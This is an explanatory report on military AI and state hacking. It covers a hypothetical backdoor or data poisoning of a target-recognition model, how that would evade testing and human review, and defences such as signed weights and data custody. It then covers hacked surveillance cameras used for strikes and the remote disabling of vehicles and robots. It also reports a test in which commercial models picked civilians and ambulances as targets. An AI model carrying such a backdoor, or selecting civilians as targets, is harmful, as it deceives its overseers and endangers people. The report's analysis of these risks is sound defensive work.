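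Much of the military's everyday use of AI is office work. By May, more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's main AI platform. An AI agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15, and a chatbot tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. More direct uses in combat are planned. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), Report's Russian-language summary of a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, covers ten military AI projects. Automatic target recognition was the top priority. The army, for example, plans to equip its XM30 fighting vehicle with sensors that find and track enemy drones.

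Other countries publish much less, but Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek suggest that China's armed forces, like America's, depend on commercial models.

### A target list with a gap in it

Suppose an army uses commercial AI to decide which enemy vehicles to strike. One model recognises vehicles in drone photographs, and another ranks them. On a typical day the system finds 5,000 vehicles, and officers review the top 300. The enemy plans to cross a river and wants to protect its bridge-laying trucks. It can hide them from the officers by making the first model overlook them or making the second rank them around 2,000th.

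Publishing misleading articles about bridge-layers would probably achieve little, because the army's own instructions and examples determine the ranking. A contractor who labels training photographs could do more by marking bridge-layers as ordinary lorries, but would have to get the false labels past supervisors. An engineer who can change the weights, or a hacker using that engineer's account, would have the most control. The enemy would want a copy of the model to practise on, so it might have to steal the weights before it could alter them reliably.

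The Pentagon has planned to train OpenAI and xAI models on classified material in a secure data centre, according to Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Company employees would see the data only in exceptional cases. Outsiders could not edit this data the way they can edit a web page, but foreign intelligence services would have more reason to recruit the people who prepare it.

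The simplest check is to test the system on photographs whose contents the testers already know. If a sound model misses 10 per cent of bridge-layers, it will miss about 20 in 200 photographs of them. A model that never detects bridge-layers will miss all 200, and the army will reject it.

The enemy could make a subtler change that raises the rate at which the model misses bridge-layers from 10 to 20 per cent. In a test with 50 photographs, the altered model would miss about ten bridge-layers instead of five. But an unaltered model would miss ten or more in about one test out of 40, so an army that tests 40 kinds of vehicle should expect one such result by chance. With 1,000 photographs, the altered model would miss about 200 instead of 100, a difference too large to put down to chance. The subtler change is also much less useful to the enemy, since it hides only one more bridge-layer in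 ten.

A backdoor avoids this problem by making the model overlook only trucks with a certain pattern painted on the roof. The test photographs don't contain the pattern, so the model passes. But soldiers have to paint the trucks and keep the pattern secret, and drones have to be able to see it through mud and camouflage nets. If image models learn triggers as precisely as the language models in Souly and colleagues' experiments, a dirty or half-covered pattern might not work.

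Human review of the list would not catch the fault, because an officer who checks 300 suggested targets may notice a school that should not be there but cannot notice that a truck is missing. Analysts have to examine photographs without looking at the list. If drones photograph 100 painted trucks a day and analysts check a random 2 per cent of the pictures by hand, they should find about two trucks a day that the system missed, or about 14 in a week, all of the same type and with the same paint. Radar, intercepted radio messages or a second model from another supplier might reveal them sooner.

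If models often make mistakes without any tampering, investigators would struggle to tell a planted error from an ordinary one. Minval Politika's *Нейросети научились выбирать цели для убийства* reports on a test in which the American company Vals AI asked leading commercial models to pick targets from drone and satellite pictures. The models often chose civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers, and in one scenario Claude Opus 5.5 chose the Minab school 70 per cent of the time. The article is a second-hand account, and the test was artificial.

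If every check fails, the enemy may save enough trucks to get its army across the river. The advantage would probably last only days, because the defenders would see the bridges and ask why nobody had struck the trucks. They might then stop trusting the whole system and sort thousands of vehicles by hand during a battle, which could hurt them more than the crossing. If the defenders find the backdoor before the war, the enemy loses its investment, and the defenders can use the painted pattern to identify the trucks.

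The enemy also cannot be sure that the backdoor will still exist when the war starts. The army may retrain the model or change suppliers, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

### Keeping a model trustworthy

Pleasants wants the armed forces to demand a chain of custody for training data and weights, meaning a record of where they came from and who has handled them. A company can record each document's source and date and store a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the document's contents. If someone later alters the document, the fingerprint no longer matches. This does not show whether the document was trustworthy when the company collected it, and nobody can read every page in a huge collection. Trusted staff could, however, check each example in a set of a few thousand used for military training. If the company later discovers bad data, good records also help it find what else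 came from the same source and retrain without it.

A developer can help customers detect tampering with a finished model by calculating a fingerprint of its weights and signing it with a secret key. The customer checks the fingerprint and signature before loading the model, and the check fails if an attacker has changed even one number in transit. A compromised model will still pass if the attacker poisoned the training data or altered the weights before the developer signed them, so the people who control the key and approve each release need close supervision.

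CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it, since general benchmarks would not have exposed R1's reaction to political words. Independent testers can do more when they have a model's weights. According to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*, Nvidia's open Nemotron models, part of the Pentagon's May agreements, allow this. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that openness improves security, and CrowdStrike's study partly supports him, because the company could run R1 without filters and read its reasoning. Still, a tester cannot find a backdoor in a model just by reading its billions of weights.

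Military testing has known weaknesses even without sabotage. The GAO found that Pentagon policies did not fully follow good practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). In October 2026, the GAO reported that military AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

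Contracts can keep people involved in important decisions. OpenAI says its military contracts rule out "high-stakes automated decisions", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Human involvement helps only if people have time to disagree with the model and information from other sources.

An army also needs to be able to replace a model it no longer trusts. Michael called it a mistake for the Pentagon to have relied on a single model, mainly because another company's might become better. Having several also makes it easier to compare answers and to switch. The Pentagon took just over seven months to remove Claude, from the order on 27 February to the announcement on 5 October. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems are "not just plug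 and play". If someone had recently altered a model's weights, an army could quickly switch to an older signed copy, but that would not help if the older copy had also been trained on the poisoned data.

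## Hacked cameras used to find and hit targets in war

The evidence that armies use hacked cameras is much stronger than the evidence that states sabotage AI models. Officials, security companies and journalists have reported that Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all looked for targets through cameras in enemy territory. A hacker who gets into a camera facing a barracks or a bridge can watch the site for months without sending a spy or a drone.

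### The strike on Ali Khamenei

On the morning of 28 February 2026, Israeli jets bombed a compound near Pasteur Street in Tehran and killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Two people familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier (*Years of surveillance, minutes of execution*, republished by The Irish Times, 2026). Their encrypted images went to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel.

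One camera was especially useful because it showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Other cameras may have recorded the same number plates on the way to work. From enough such sightings, an analyst can work out where a guard lives, when his shift starts and which official leaves the compound when he is on duty. Algorithms added the guards' addresses, hours, routes and usual assignments to Israel's files, building what intelligence officers call a "pattern of life". A change in that pattern, such as a driver coming in early, can reveal an official's plans even if the official stays out of sight.

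The cameras were one of hundreds of intelligence sources. Israel had also penetrated mobile phone networks, and its foreign intelligence agency, Mossad, had recruited agents in Iran. Israeli doctrine requires two senior officers, working separately, to confirm that a target is present and who is with him. On the day, signals intelligence, including the cameras and phone networks, indicated that Khamenei's meeting was going ahead and that senior officials were on their way. Both of the newspaper's informants said the CIA had something more concrete, a human source. The CIA declined to comment.

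The strike also depended on factors other than surveillance. American cyberattacks disrupted Iran's communications, and Israel interfered with about a dozen phone masts near Pasteur Street so that callers trying to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. The jets had been in the air for hours and fired up to 30 precision weapons. Khamenei was also above ground, although he had two bunkers that one informant said Israeli bombs could not have reached.

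The location of Khamenei's offices was well known, but the planners needed to know when he would be there and with whom. The human source may have told them that without help from the cameras. The cameras probably contributed most by showing what was normal around the compound, which made changes easier to notice, and by providing separate confirmation on the day of the strike.

### What supports the account

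An Associated Press (AP) report, republished by SecurityWeek as *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, gives a very similar account. It cites two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. Both described the camera with the useful angle, but the AP attributes the claim about almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras only to the person briefed. Some of the same people may have spoken to both news organisations, so the two reports may have fewer than four separate sources between them. Israeli officials also have reasons to tell this story even if it is incomplete, because it makes Iran's leaders distrust their own equipment and draws attention away from human agents.

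In 2021 an Iranian exile group published footage from Tehran's Evin prison. In 2022 another group said it had hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city, and it posted gigabytes of footage and internal data. These leaks are good evidence that outsiders could get into Iranian cameras, but they do not show that Israel had access.

Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said in September 2025 that all the cameras at Tehran's intersections were under Israel's control. During the 12-day war that June, Israel had bombed a meeting of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and injured President Masoud Pezeshkian. Iranian lawmakers and an Israeli documentary both say that Israel found the meeting with the help of Tehran's cameras. Nabavian had little reason to overstate Israel's abilities, but he may have been repeating a suspicion.

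Israel could have had access to nearly every camera without copying everything they filmed. If Tehran had 10,000 traffic cameras, each producing one megabit of compressed video a second, copying all of it would take a constant ten gigabits a second, or about 108 terabytes a day. Iranian network engineers would probably have noticed that within a few years. It would have been easier to hide the transfer of footage from a few chosen cameras, or of short records of which number plate passed which camera and when.

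Nobody has explained publicly how Israel got into the cameras. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*, suspects that they were on a private network with no direct connection to the internet. Getting into such a network is hard and may require an insider or a flaw that nobody else knows about. An intelligence agency can look for flaws by buying the same camera models and taking them apart. Once inside the network, an intruder often needs no password to access the cameras, because their designers assumed that nobody hostile would get that far.

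### A surveillance network that served the enemy

Iran had installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. Facial recognition in the subway identifies women who do not wear the compulsory headscarf. Conor Healy of IPVM, a publication that researches surveillance equipment, finds it ironic that cameras meant to make a government's rule unassailable may expose its leaders to assassins.

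The risk Healy describes in authoritarian states comes from the network's design and would exist under any government. Police want broad coverage, automatic recognition and all the footage in one place. So does an intruder, who would otherwise have to break into thousands of shopkeepers' cameras one at a time to get a comparable view. Some cameras also analyse the pictures themselves and send out numerical descriptions of faces with the video, so an intruder can get the identifications without having to analyse the footage.

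Sanctions also make it hard for Iran to buy up-to-date equipment, so it often relies on Chinese electronics, older systems and pirated software. After Nabavian's warning, the government could have switched off the cameras around its leaders' offices, but it would have lost part of its own view of central Tehran just before the nationwide protests of January 2026. It is not known whether officials considered doing so.

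### Iran's use of Israeli cameras

In the June 2025 war, an Iranian ballistic missile hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot. In December, Yossi Karadi, head of Israel's National Cyber Directorate, said the attackers had taken over a street camera facing the building. According to the Jerusalem Post's account of his speech, Iran took control just before the missile hit. But Iran International's *Iranian cyber attacks broad enough to target every Israeli, official says* (2025) quotes him as describing a camera that overlooked a building "that had just been bombed", which suggests the takeover came afterwards.

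The timing matters because a camera hacked before the strike might have helped Iran choose when to attack, or been ready to film the result, while one hacked afterwards could only have shown the damage. Later accounts mostly repeat the claim that the hack came first without adding evidence for it.

Other evidence from that war suggests that Iran wanted camera access to assess damage. Refael Franco, a former Israeli cybersecurity official, said on the radio that the Iranians had spent two or three days trying to connect to cameras to see where their missiles had landed and improve their precision, according to The Record's *Israeli officials say Iran exploiting security cameras to guide missile strikes*. Israel censors broadcasts from places that missiles have hit, so hacked cameras could give Iran footage that was not shown on television.

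Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, has published the most precise timeline, in *New Amazon Threat Intelligence findings*. It reports that MuddyWater, a group the US government links to Iran's intelligence ministry, set up a server on 13 May 2025. On 17 June the group used that server to reach a hacked one that carried live camera streams from Jerusalem, and on 23 June Iran fired missiles at the city. AWS calls the timing "not coincidental" and notes that Israeli authorities warned about hacked cameras on the day of the attack.

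The evidence that Iran accessed the cameras is more convincing than the evidence that this access helped it carry out the strike. Bloomberg Government's *Israeli Officials Warn Iran Is Hijacking Security Cameras to Spy* (2025) had already reported the warning on 20 June. Iranian missiles had hit Tel Aviv that week, so almost any break-in during the war would have come within days of an attack. AWS does not identify any camera that helped Iran aim at a particular target.

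When war began again on 28 February 2026, the Israeli security company Check Point saw a sharp rise in attempts to break into cameras in Israel, Qatar, Bahrain, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates and Cyprus. The next day it saw the same in parts of Lebanon. Check Point Research's *Interplay between Iranian Targeting of IP Cameras and Physical Warfare* (2026) attributes the attempts to several hacking groups linked to Iran. The attempts targeted only two Chinese brands, Hikvision and Dahua, and used flaws that already had patches. Check Point did not say how many attempts succeeded.

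Check Point suggests that a wave of such attempts could give early warning of missile attacks. It matches earlier waves to events such as Iran's closure of its airspace in mid-January and an American commander's visit to Israel on 24 January. But there were so many alarms that winter that a wave on almost any date would have matched something. Testing whether the signal is useful would require issuing warnings in advance and counting how many were false.

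Israel's cyber directorate has since confirmed to *The Wall Street Journal* that Iran-linked groups hacked more than 250 cameras that it considered sensitive for national security, including number-plate readers and cameras near military outposts on the Lebanese border. The newspaper's investigation, republished by Mint as *Video cameras are everywhere—and now they are being hacked for war*, dates the hacks to 2026. The Israeli site NEWSru dates them to between April 2025 and April 2026, which would include the June war.

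A poultry farmer in northern Israel noticed that the app for the camera pointed at his chicken coop had changed to Arabic. The directorate found that hackers had taken over the camera and could see Israeli forces moving along the border behind the coop.

### Cameras on the aid routes to Ukraine

Russia has also used hacked cameras to track weapons and other aid on their way to Ukraine. More than 20 agencies from 11 countries described the campaign in May 2025 in CISA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* and blamed it on Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

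The unit began trying to access cameras on a large scale as early as March 2022, mostly by sending automated requests with well-known default passwords. If a camera accepted one, it returned a snapshot and some technical details, which let the hackers quickly judge whether the view was useful. In a sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, 81 per cent of the attempts were against cameras in Ukraine. Most of the rest were in four neighbouring NATO countries, with 9.9 per cent in Romania, 4 per cent in Poland, 2.8 per cent in Hungary and 1.7 per cent in Slovakia. The agencies did not publish a success rate.

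The unit also broke into transport companies and looked for shipping documents that listed train and container numbers, routes and contents. It might learn from a document that a certain train would carry ammunition to the border on Tuesday, then could use a camera at the crossing to check whether the train had arrived. The agencies judged that the unit "likely" used cameras near border crossings, military sites and railway stations in this way. The unit also watched public traffic cameras, which required no hacking.

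In July 2026 the Dutch intelligence services AIVD and MIVD reported in *Russische statelijke actoren compromitteren IP-camera's in Europa voor militaire doeleinden* that Russia had used pictures from hacked cameras to locate Ukrainian soldiers and then try to kill them and destroy their equipment. Outside Ukraine, they had seen Russia collect information this way but not use it for an attack. The Record's *NATO logistics, Ukrainian troops are top subjects of Russian camera hacks* adds that the services found a small number of hacked cameras along military routes in the Netherlands. Moscow has repeatedly denied hacking Western countries. The Dutch services did not publish the intelligence behind their conclusions, but they made a specific claim under their own names, which makes it stronger than one from anonymous officials.

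Hackers who support Ukraine have also used cameras this way. One international group, Team OneFist, says it watched Russia's bridge to Crimea through the bridge's own cameras early in the war. The footage showed that Russia had installed motion detectors under the bridge to stop attacks from the water, so planners could take them into account. The group also helped Ukrainian forces find and attack a secret Russian air base in late 2022, according to the *Journal*.

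### Why cameras are easy to hack

About 1.2 billion cameras are connected to the internet. Many still use their factory password, and search engines for connected devices list cameras by brand, so a hacker can quickly find every exposed camera of a model with a known weakness. Paul Marrapese, a security engineer who has studied cameras since 2019, told the AP that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds, including almost 2,000 in Iran.

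Cameras also stay in use for years without anyone maintaining their software. Xu Zou of Palo Alto Networks told the *Journal* that building managers often install cameras, and "their job is to mount that camera, power it on, and walk away". A company's own security staff may not know that the camera exists. One of the flaws that Iranian hackers tried to exploit in 2026 had been public since 2017, so a camera that nobody had updated since then was still vulnerable.

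Marrapese found serious flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells that were sold under dozens of brand names but shared software from a few Chinese manufacturers. Many of these devices have an identification number that helps the owner's phone find them. An attacker with the number could also find the device, and in some cases take full control of it without a password. The owner can't change the number, even by replacing the device's software.

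### Searching footage that nobody could watch

Ten thousand cameras record 240,000 hours of video a day. To see it all, an intelligence service would need 30,000 people each watching one screen for eight hours a day. For a long time, the need for so many viewers protected most footage, even when hackers could reach it.

Image recognition removes much of that protection. The software goes through the video once, picks out people and vehicles, and stores the time and place of each sighting. It also turns each face or vehicle into a list of numbers, chosen so that two pictures of the same person produce similar lists. An analyst can then search for every green lorry with a covered load, or use one photograph of a guard to find where else he has appeared. The computer compares the lists instead of replaying the video, so a search that once took a team weeks can take seconds.

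The Dutch services provide the clearest evidence that a state automatically searches footage from hacked cameras. They found that the Russian service does this to look for military vehicles and their cargo. The evidence for Tehran is vaguer, since the *Financial Times* mentions only "complex algorithms". The AI used to analyse footage is different from the language models that American commanders used to sort targets in the same war, and much of it is older.

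Searching so much footage also produces false matches. Suppose a city's cameras record five million faces a day, and the software mistakes one in 100,000 for a certain bodyguard. It will produce 50 false matches a day, perhaps alongside ten real ones. Over several weeks an analyst can tell them apart, because the real sightings follow the same route at the same hours and the false ones are scattered across the city. An analyst who has only a single sighting from an hour before a strike can't check it this way. This is one reason why years of access are more useful than a brief look, and why a commander still needs other sources.

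### Before, during and after a strike

Most known uses of hacked cameras come before a strike. Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols ahead of its attack on 7 October 2023, according to Israeli media. Karadi said that Iran used parking and road cameras in June 2025 to follow prominent Israelis it aimed to harm. In March 2026 he described similar attempts to watch members of the security services, CTech reported. Such surveillance can take months and can continue despite interruptions, because a camera that goes offline may be back the next day.

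During a strike, a camera can confirm that the target is there and help with aim. Amit Assa, a former official of Israel's domestic security service, said that seeing a person's face on a screen helps a commander decide to fire. Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that Russia hacked residential cameras in Kyiv in 2024 to find targets and adjust its missile attacks. According to ASIS International's *Nation-States Use Compromised Surveillance Cameras for Targeting, Report Says*, those cameras were also used to observe air defences.

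Steve Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, told CyberScoop that planners can make "live adjustments of targeting while you have weapons in flight". This requires a weapon that can receive new instructions after launch, and none of the public cases includes a documented example of such an adjustment. More often, the correction would apply to the next missile. If three missiles land about 400 metres north of a power station, the crew can move its aim south. If they land randomly around it, the crew can see the misses on camera but can't use them to correct its aim.

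After a strike, a hacked camera can show within seconds which building is burning, while a satellite may not pass for hours, and cloud may then block its view. An army that knows it has destroyed a target can use its next missile on something else. However, the explosion may destroy the camera or cut its power, and a view from the street shows little of the damage to a basement. Gulf governments also worry that footage could help an attacker assess damage. They have banned residents from filming Iranian strikes, and the United Arab Emirates has arrested dozens of people for sharing videos.

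Peter W. Singer, who studies military technology at the research institute New America, says hacked cameras appeal because of their low cost, since the other side has already bought them and put them all over the city. They are cheaper to use than satellites and harder to notice than drones.

### Civilian cameras and the law of war

International law has no general ban on espionage, and armies at war may collect intelligence about their enemies. Hacking a farmer's camera is a crime in most countries, but it probably doesn't violate the law of war by itself. The ordinary rules of war still apply to how an army uses the pictures. It may attack soldiers and military objectives but not civilians, and it has to do what is feasible to check what it is about to hit. A live view of the target makes more checking feasible, so a commander who has one has less excuse for failing to notice civilians.

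A hacked camera can lose its legal protection from attack. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, defines a military objective as an object whose nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and whose destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage. Israel, Iran and the United States have not ratified the protocol, but lawyers widely treat the definition as binding on everyone. A camera guiding missiles could meet it because of how the enemy is using the camera. A government would rarely need to bomb a hacked camera on its own territory, though, because it could unplug it.

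A camera owner who doesn't know that hackers are watching through his camera remains a civilian protected from attack. But someone who knowingly streams troop movements to an enemy might count as taking a direct part in the fighting and lose that protection while doing so.

Governments of countries at peace mostly respond to camera hacking through criminal law and diplomacy. The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of cameras on its military routes, according to The Public's *The Netherlands summoned the Russian ambassador over the hacking of CCTV cameras*. States disagree about whether this kind of remote spying violates another country's sovereignty.

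### Which defences work

Simple precautions would stop most of the mass campaigns. Russian and Iranian hackers relied heavily on default passwords and old flaws, so an owner who sets a new password and installs updates is no longer an easy target. Taking the camera off the public internet helps even more, because automated scans can't find it. The owner can still watch from elsewhere through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection that requires a login. Check Point also advises keeping cameras on a separate part of the network, so that hackers can't use one to reach more important machines.

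It is difficult to get millions of owners to do this. Israel's cyber directorate has warned the public repeatedly since June 2025, yet it still counts tens of thousands of vulnerable cameras in the country. In March 2026 Karadi said the directorate had blocked 50 hacking attempts that could have given hackers deeper access to networks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*. Ukraine has intervened on a larger scale. The SBU says it has secured, turned or blocked about 40,000 risky cameras since 2022, but it does not say how many had been hacked.

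Some Western countries have banned certain Chinese camera brands, and the Dutch services advise buyers to consider where a camera comes from. A ban makes sense if the worry is that a manufacturer might help its own government. It would have done less against the Russian and Iranian hackers, who got in through weak passwords and missing updates, problems that cameras from any country can have.

Turning a camera away from sensitive areas is one of the few measures that still helps after it has been hacked. The Israeli directorate changed the angle of the poultry farmer's camera so it showed the coop instead of the border. The Dutch services recommend this too, as well as blurring sensitive parts of the picture. Blurring is probably the weaker choice, since a hacker with full control of the camera may be able to switch it off.

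Passwords and updates offer much less protection against an intelligence service that spends years on a closed government network, as Israel reportedly did in Tehran. Defenders of such a network have to assume that someone may get in, and watch for cameras that send data to unfamiliar places. They can also make the pictures much less useful by having guards vary their routes and where they park, which helps even if no one ever finds the intruder.

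## Remote control of cars, buses and robots

Software controls the motors, locks and batteries of a car, bus or robot, so someone who gains access to that software may be able to stop the machine. Manufacturers keep this kind of access to vehicles they have sold because they need it for repairs. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, examined what a Chinese manufacturer could do with that access.

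### What an over-the-air update can change

A modern vehicle contains many small computers that control parts such as the battery, doors and brakes. They exchange messages over an internal network. One of them, the telematics unit, has a SIM card and communicates with the manufacturer's server. To update the vehicle, the manufacturer writes new software, signs it with a secret key and puts it on the server. The telematics unit downloads the software, checks the signature and passes the update to the computer it is meant for. That computer then replaces its old program and restarts. Some vehicles install updates only after the owner approves them.

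As with signed model weights, a valid signature does not show that the software is harmless. A hacker has to steal the key, break into the server or find a flaw in the vehicle, and a patch may shut the hacker out again. The supplier already has the key and the server, and its customers want to stay connected. A government that can order the supplier to send a malicious update doesn't have to hack anything, and the update would pass the vehicle's checks. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work, which is the main reason Western officials worry about Chinese suppliers in particular.

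Companies outside China can also disable vehicles remotely. General Motors has built this ability into American cars since the 2009 model year. After an owner reports a theft and the police have the car in sight, the company's OnStar service can send a signal that gradually cuts engine power but leaves the steering and brakes working. In October 2009, OnStar used the signal to stop a Chevrolet Tahoe that an armed man had taken in Visalia, California.

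In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, Russian troops took farm machines worth about $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya. A Ukrainian businessman familiar with the theft said someone had locked the machines remotely, so the thieves could not start them. He is the main source for this account, but the machines did have the connection needed for remote locking.

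### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter tested two electric buses in a disused mine near Oslo, where the rock blocked mobile signals so the manufacturers could not reach them. One was a new bus from Yutong, the Chinese company that makes more buses than any other, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch manufacturer. The testers took both vehicles apart, according to MojaNorwegia's *China Could Shut Down Buses in Oslo. Test Reveals Major Security Risks*. In an earlier project with a similar method, Indstøy and Tjomsland's *Lion Cage*, about ten experts studied two and a half years of data from a Chinese NIO car that one of them owned.

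Ruter tested whether the buses' cameras could send pictures abroad and whether a supplier could use its update connection to interfere with a bus. In *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Ruter reported that the cameras were not connected to the internet, so they could not transmit anything. The Dutch bus could not receive updates over the air, so anyone changing its software had to plug in a cable.

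The Yutong bus could receive software updates remotely. Its manufacturer had access to the control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card. That the card was Romanian is probably unimportant, since manufacturers often use one country's mobile service for vehicles across Europe. Ruter, which tested the bus, concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop it or make it unusable. Nobody could drive it remotely, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

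Ruter described a route to the bus's power supply but did not report that the testers had sent a command through it to stop the bus. Some later writers have left out this limitation. In a commentary on what the test means for Singapore, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies there, wrote that Yutong could disable the buses "at will". ScandAsia reported that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access.

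The testers did find a possible route for hackers through security flaws in a Chinese update platform used by several manufacturers, including Yutong. The platform's provider fixed the flaws after the testers reported them. Ruter did not publish what the flaws would have allowed. A shared platform is an attractive target because an intruder might use it to reach vehicles from more than one company.

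Yutong called remote control "technically impossible". According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said the telematics unit had no physical connection to the steering, brakes or propulsion. It also said that updates needed the operator's approval and changed only comfort, display and diagnostic functions. Yutong said it stored its European data on Amazon servers in Frankfurt.

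Part of this reply concerns remote control of the brakes, which Ruter did not allege. A bus cannot leave the depot if its battery system does not supply power, even if nobody can control its brakes remotely. The two accounts conflict over whether an update can affect anything the bus needs in order to move. An independent laboratory could settle this by sending a harmless test update to the battery controller, but neither side has published such a test. Ruter's account is somewhat more credible because its testers examined a disassembled bus, whereas Yutong was defending its sales. The location of the servers is irrelevant, since a company can send commands through a server in Frankfurt as easily as through one in Zhengzhou.

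Ruter can quickly put a bus out of the manufacturer's reach by removing its SIM card, because the bus has no other link to the outside world, as Bus-News noted. Ruter is also building firewalls and a system that delays incoming signals so that staff can examine updates before they reach a bus. These measures should stop a sudden command to shut down the fleet. They would be less effective against an update that behaves normally for months until a set date triggers a backdoor.

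### What hackers have done to cars and robots

The best-known car hack dates from 2015. The American researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee from miles away while the journalist Andy Greenberg drove it on a motorway. They entered through the entertainment system's mobile connection and moved to the car's internal network. They turned on the wipers, then cut the transmission, so the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. The manufacturer, Fiat Chrysler, recalled 1.4 million vehicles; neither it nor the researchers had any connection to China.

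For a test on Australian television in September 2026, the security specialist Dan Hreszczuk had two weeks with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup truck. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV*, he locked the driver in, played loud music and listened through the cabin microphone. He also recorded the driver's voice and edited it into a command that extracted personal details from the driver's iPhone. Antena 3's *Un hacker a preluat controlul asupra unei mașini BYD*, a Romanian report on the programme, adds that he switched off the headlights while the truck was moving at about 30 kilometres an hour. He could not reach the brakes or the cameras.

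Hreszczuk needed physical access to the truck. His company, Fortify Labs, explained in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that he first installed software from inside the cabin, using a publicly known technique, and could then control it from elsewhere. For the lights and wipers, he connected a small computer to the truck's wiring to imitate a vehicle computer that a hacker had already taken over. He had replaced BYD's SIM card with his own mobile connection, so he never tested BYD's servers.

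Fortify Labs says the programme asked it to simulate a manufacturer's access and show how someone could abuse it, not how an outsider would get in. Viewers could easily miss this distinction, and some news reports did. SC Media's *BYD Shark 6 remotely hacked, exposing vehicle controls and cabin audio* does not mention that the hacker had to be in the truck first.

BYD reproduced the weakness and promised an over-the-air update to close it, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026). The company also said the driver would have to accept an on-screen prompt before the software could use the microphone or location. The prompt offers little protection if the intruder is in the driver's seat when it appears. The same programme gave a more direct example of what suppliers can see, in which an unnamed insider at Xpeng, another Chinese carmaker, allegedly followed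 a car's location, speed, occupied seats and steering angle as a reporter used it.

Researchers have found security weaknesses in Chinese-made robots. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre found that Unitree had sold its Go1 robot dog with an undocumented remote access service. Anyone with the service's key could find robots that were online, look through their cameras and control them. Later that year they described a flaw in newer Unitree models, including a humanoid, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take over a robot and use it to infect others nearby. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a programmer, was trying to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a games controller when he found that the company's servers also gave him access to about 7,000 other people's vacuums. None of these findings shows that the Chinese state used the access, but the Go1 and DJI cases show that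 hackers can use a supplier's connection to reach thousands of machines.

### How many stopped cars cut up a city

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models an attack on Manhattan to estimate the effect of hackers stopping thousands of vehicles. It leaves out how the hackers would get in, and assumes that many cars stop at the same moment and stay where they are.

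A stopped car can do more than slow traffic. If two cars stop almost side by side on a two-lane road, nobody can get past them, not even an ambulance. Let *L* be the length of the road, ℓ its number of lanes and ρ the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. Let *s* be the smallest distance between the centres of two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes that lets another car weave between them, which Vivek and colleagues put at 14 metres. The probability that disabled cars block the road completely is then

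$$P = 1 - \left[1 - \left(\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\left(2-\frac{s}{L}\right)^{\ell-1}\right]^{(L\rho)^{\ell}}$$

If six disabled cars stop at random positions in each lane of a two-lane road one kilometre long, any given pair in neighbouring lanes has a 2.8 per cent chance of being within 14 metres of each other. There are 6 × 6 = 36 such pairs, so the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972³⁶, or about 36 per cent. The road is therefore blocked in about 64 per cent of cases. With a third lane, three cars have to line up, and the chance of a blockage falls to 15 per cent.

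Vivek and colleagues checked the formula against simulated traffic and recorded positions of real cars on American roads, and it fitted both closely. They then applied it to every street on a map of Manhattan, marked each street as open or blocked according to its probability of being blocked, and checked which junctions drivers could still travel between.

With fewer than about ten disabled cars per kilometre per lane, only small parts of the street network were cut off. At about 13, Manhattan split into disconnected areas of similar size, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. Above 20, almost every street was blocked. The threshold of 13 is about 10 per cent of the cars that would fit bumper to bumper, or about 30 per cent of the cars present in moderate traffic.

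Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for roughly 10 per cent of registered vehicles. According to the model, disabling every car from one of these manufacturers during rush hour would have a more than 40 per cent chance of splitting the city, and disabling every car from two would raise the chance above 95 per cent. In one run of a smaller attack, 2,500 disabled cars left Manhattan as a whole connected but blocked more than 70 per cent of the streets in a neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

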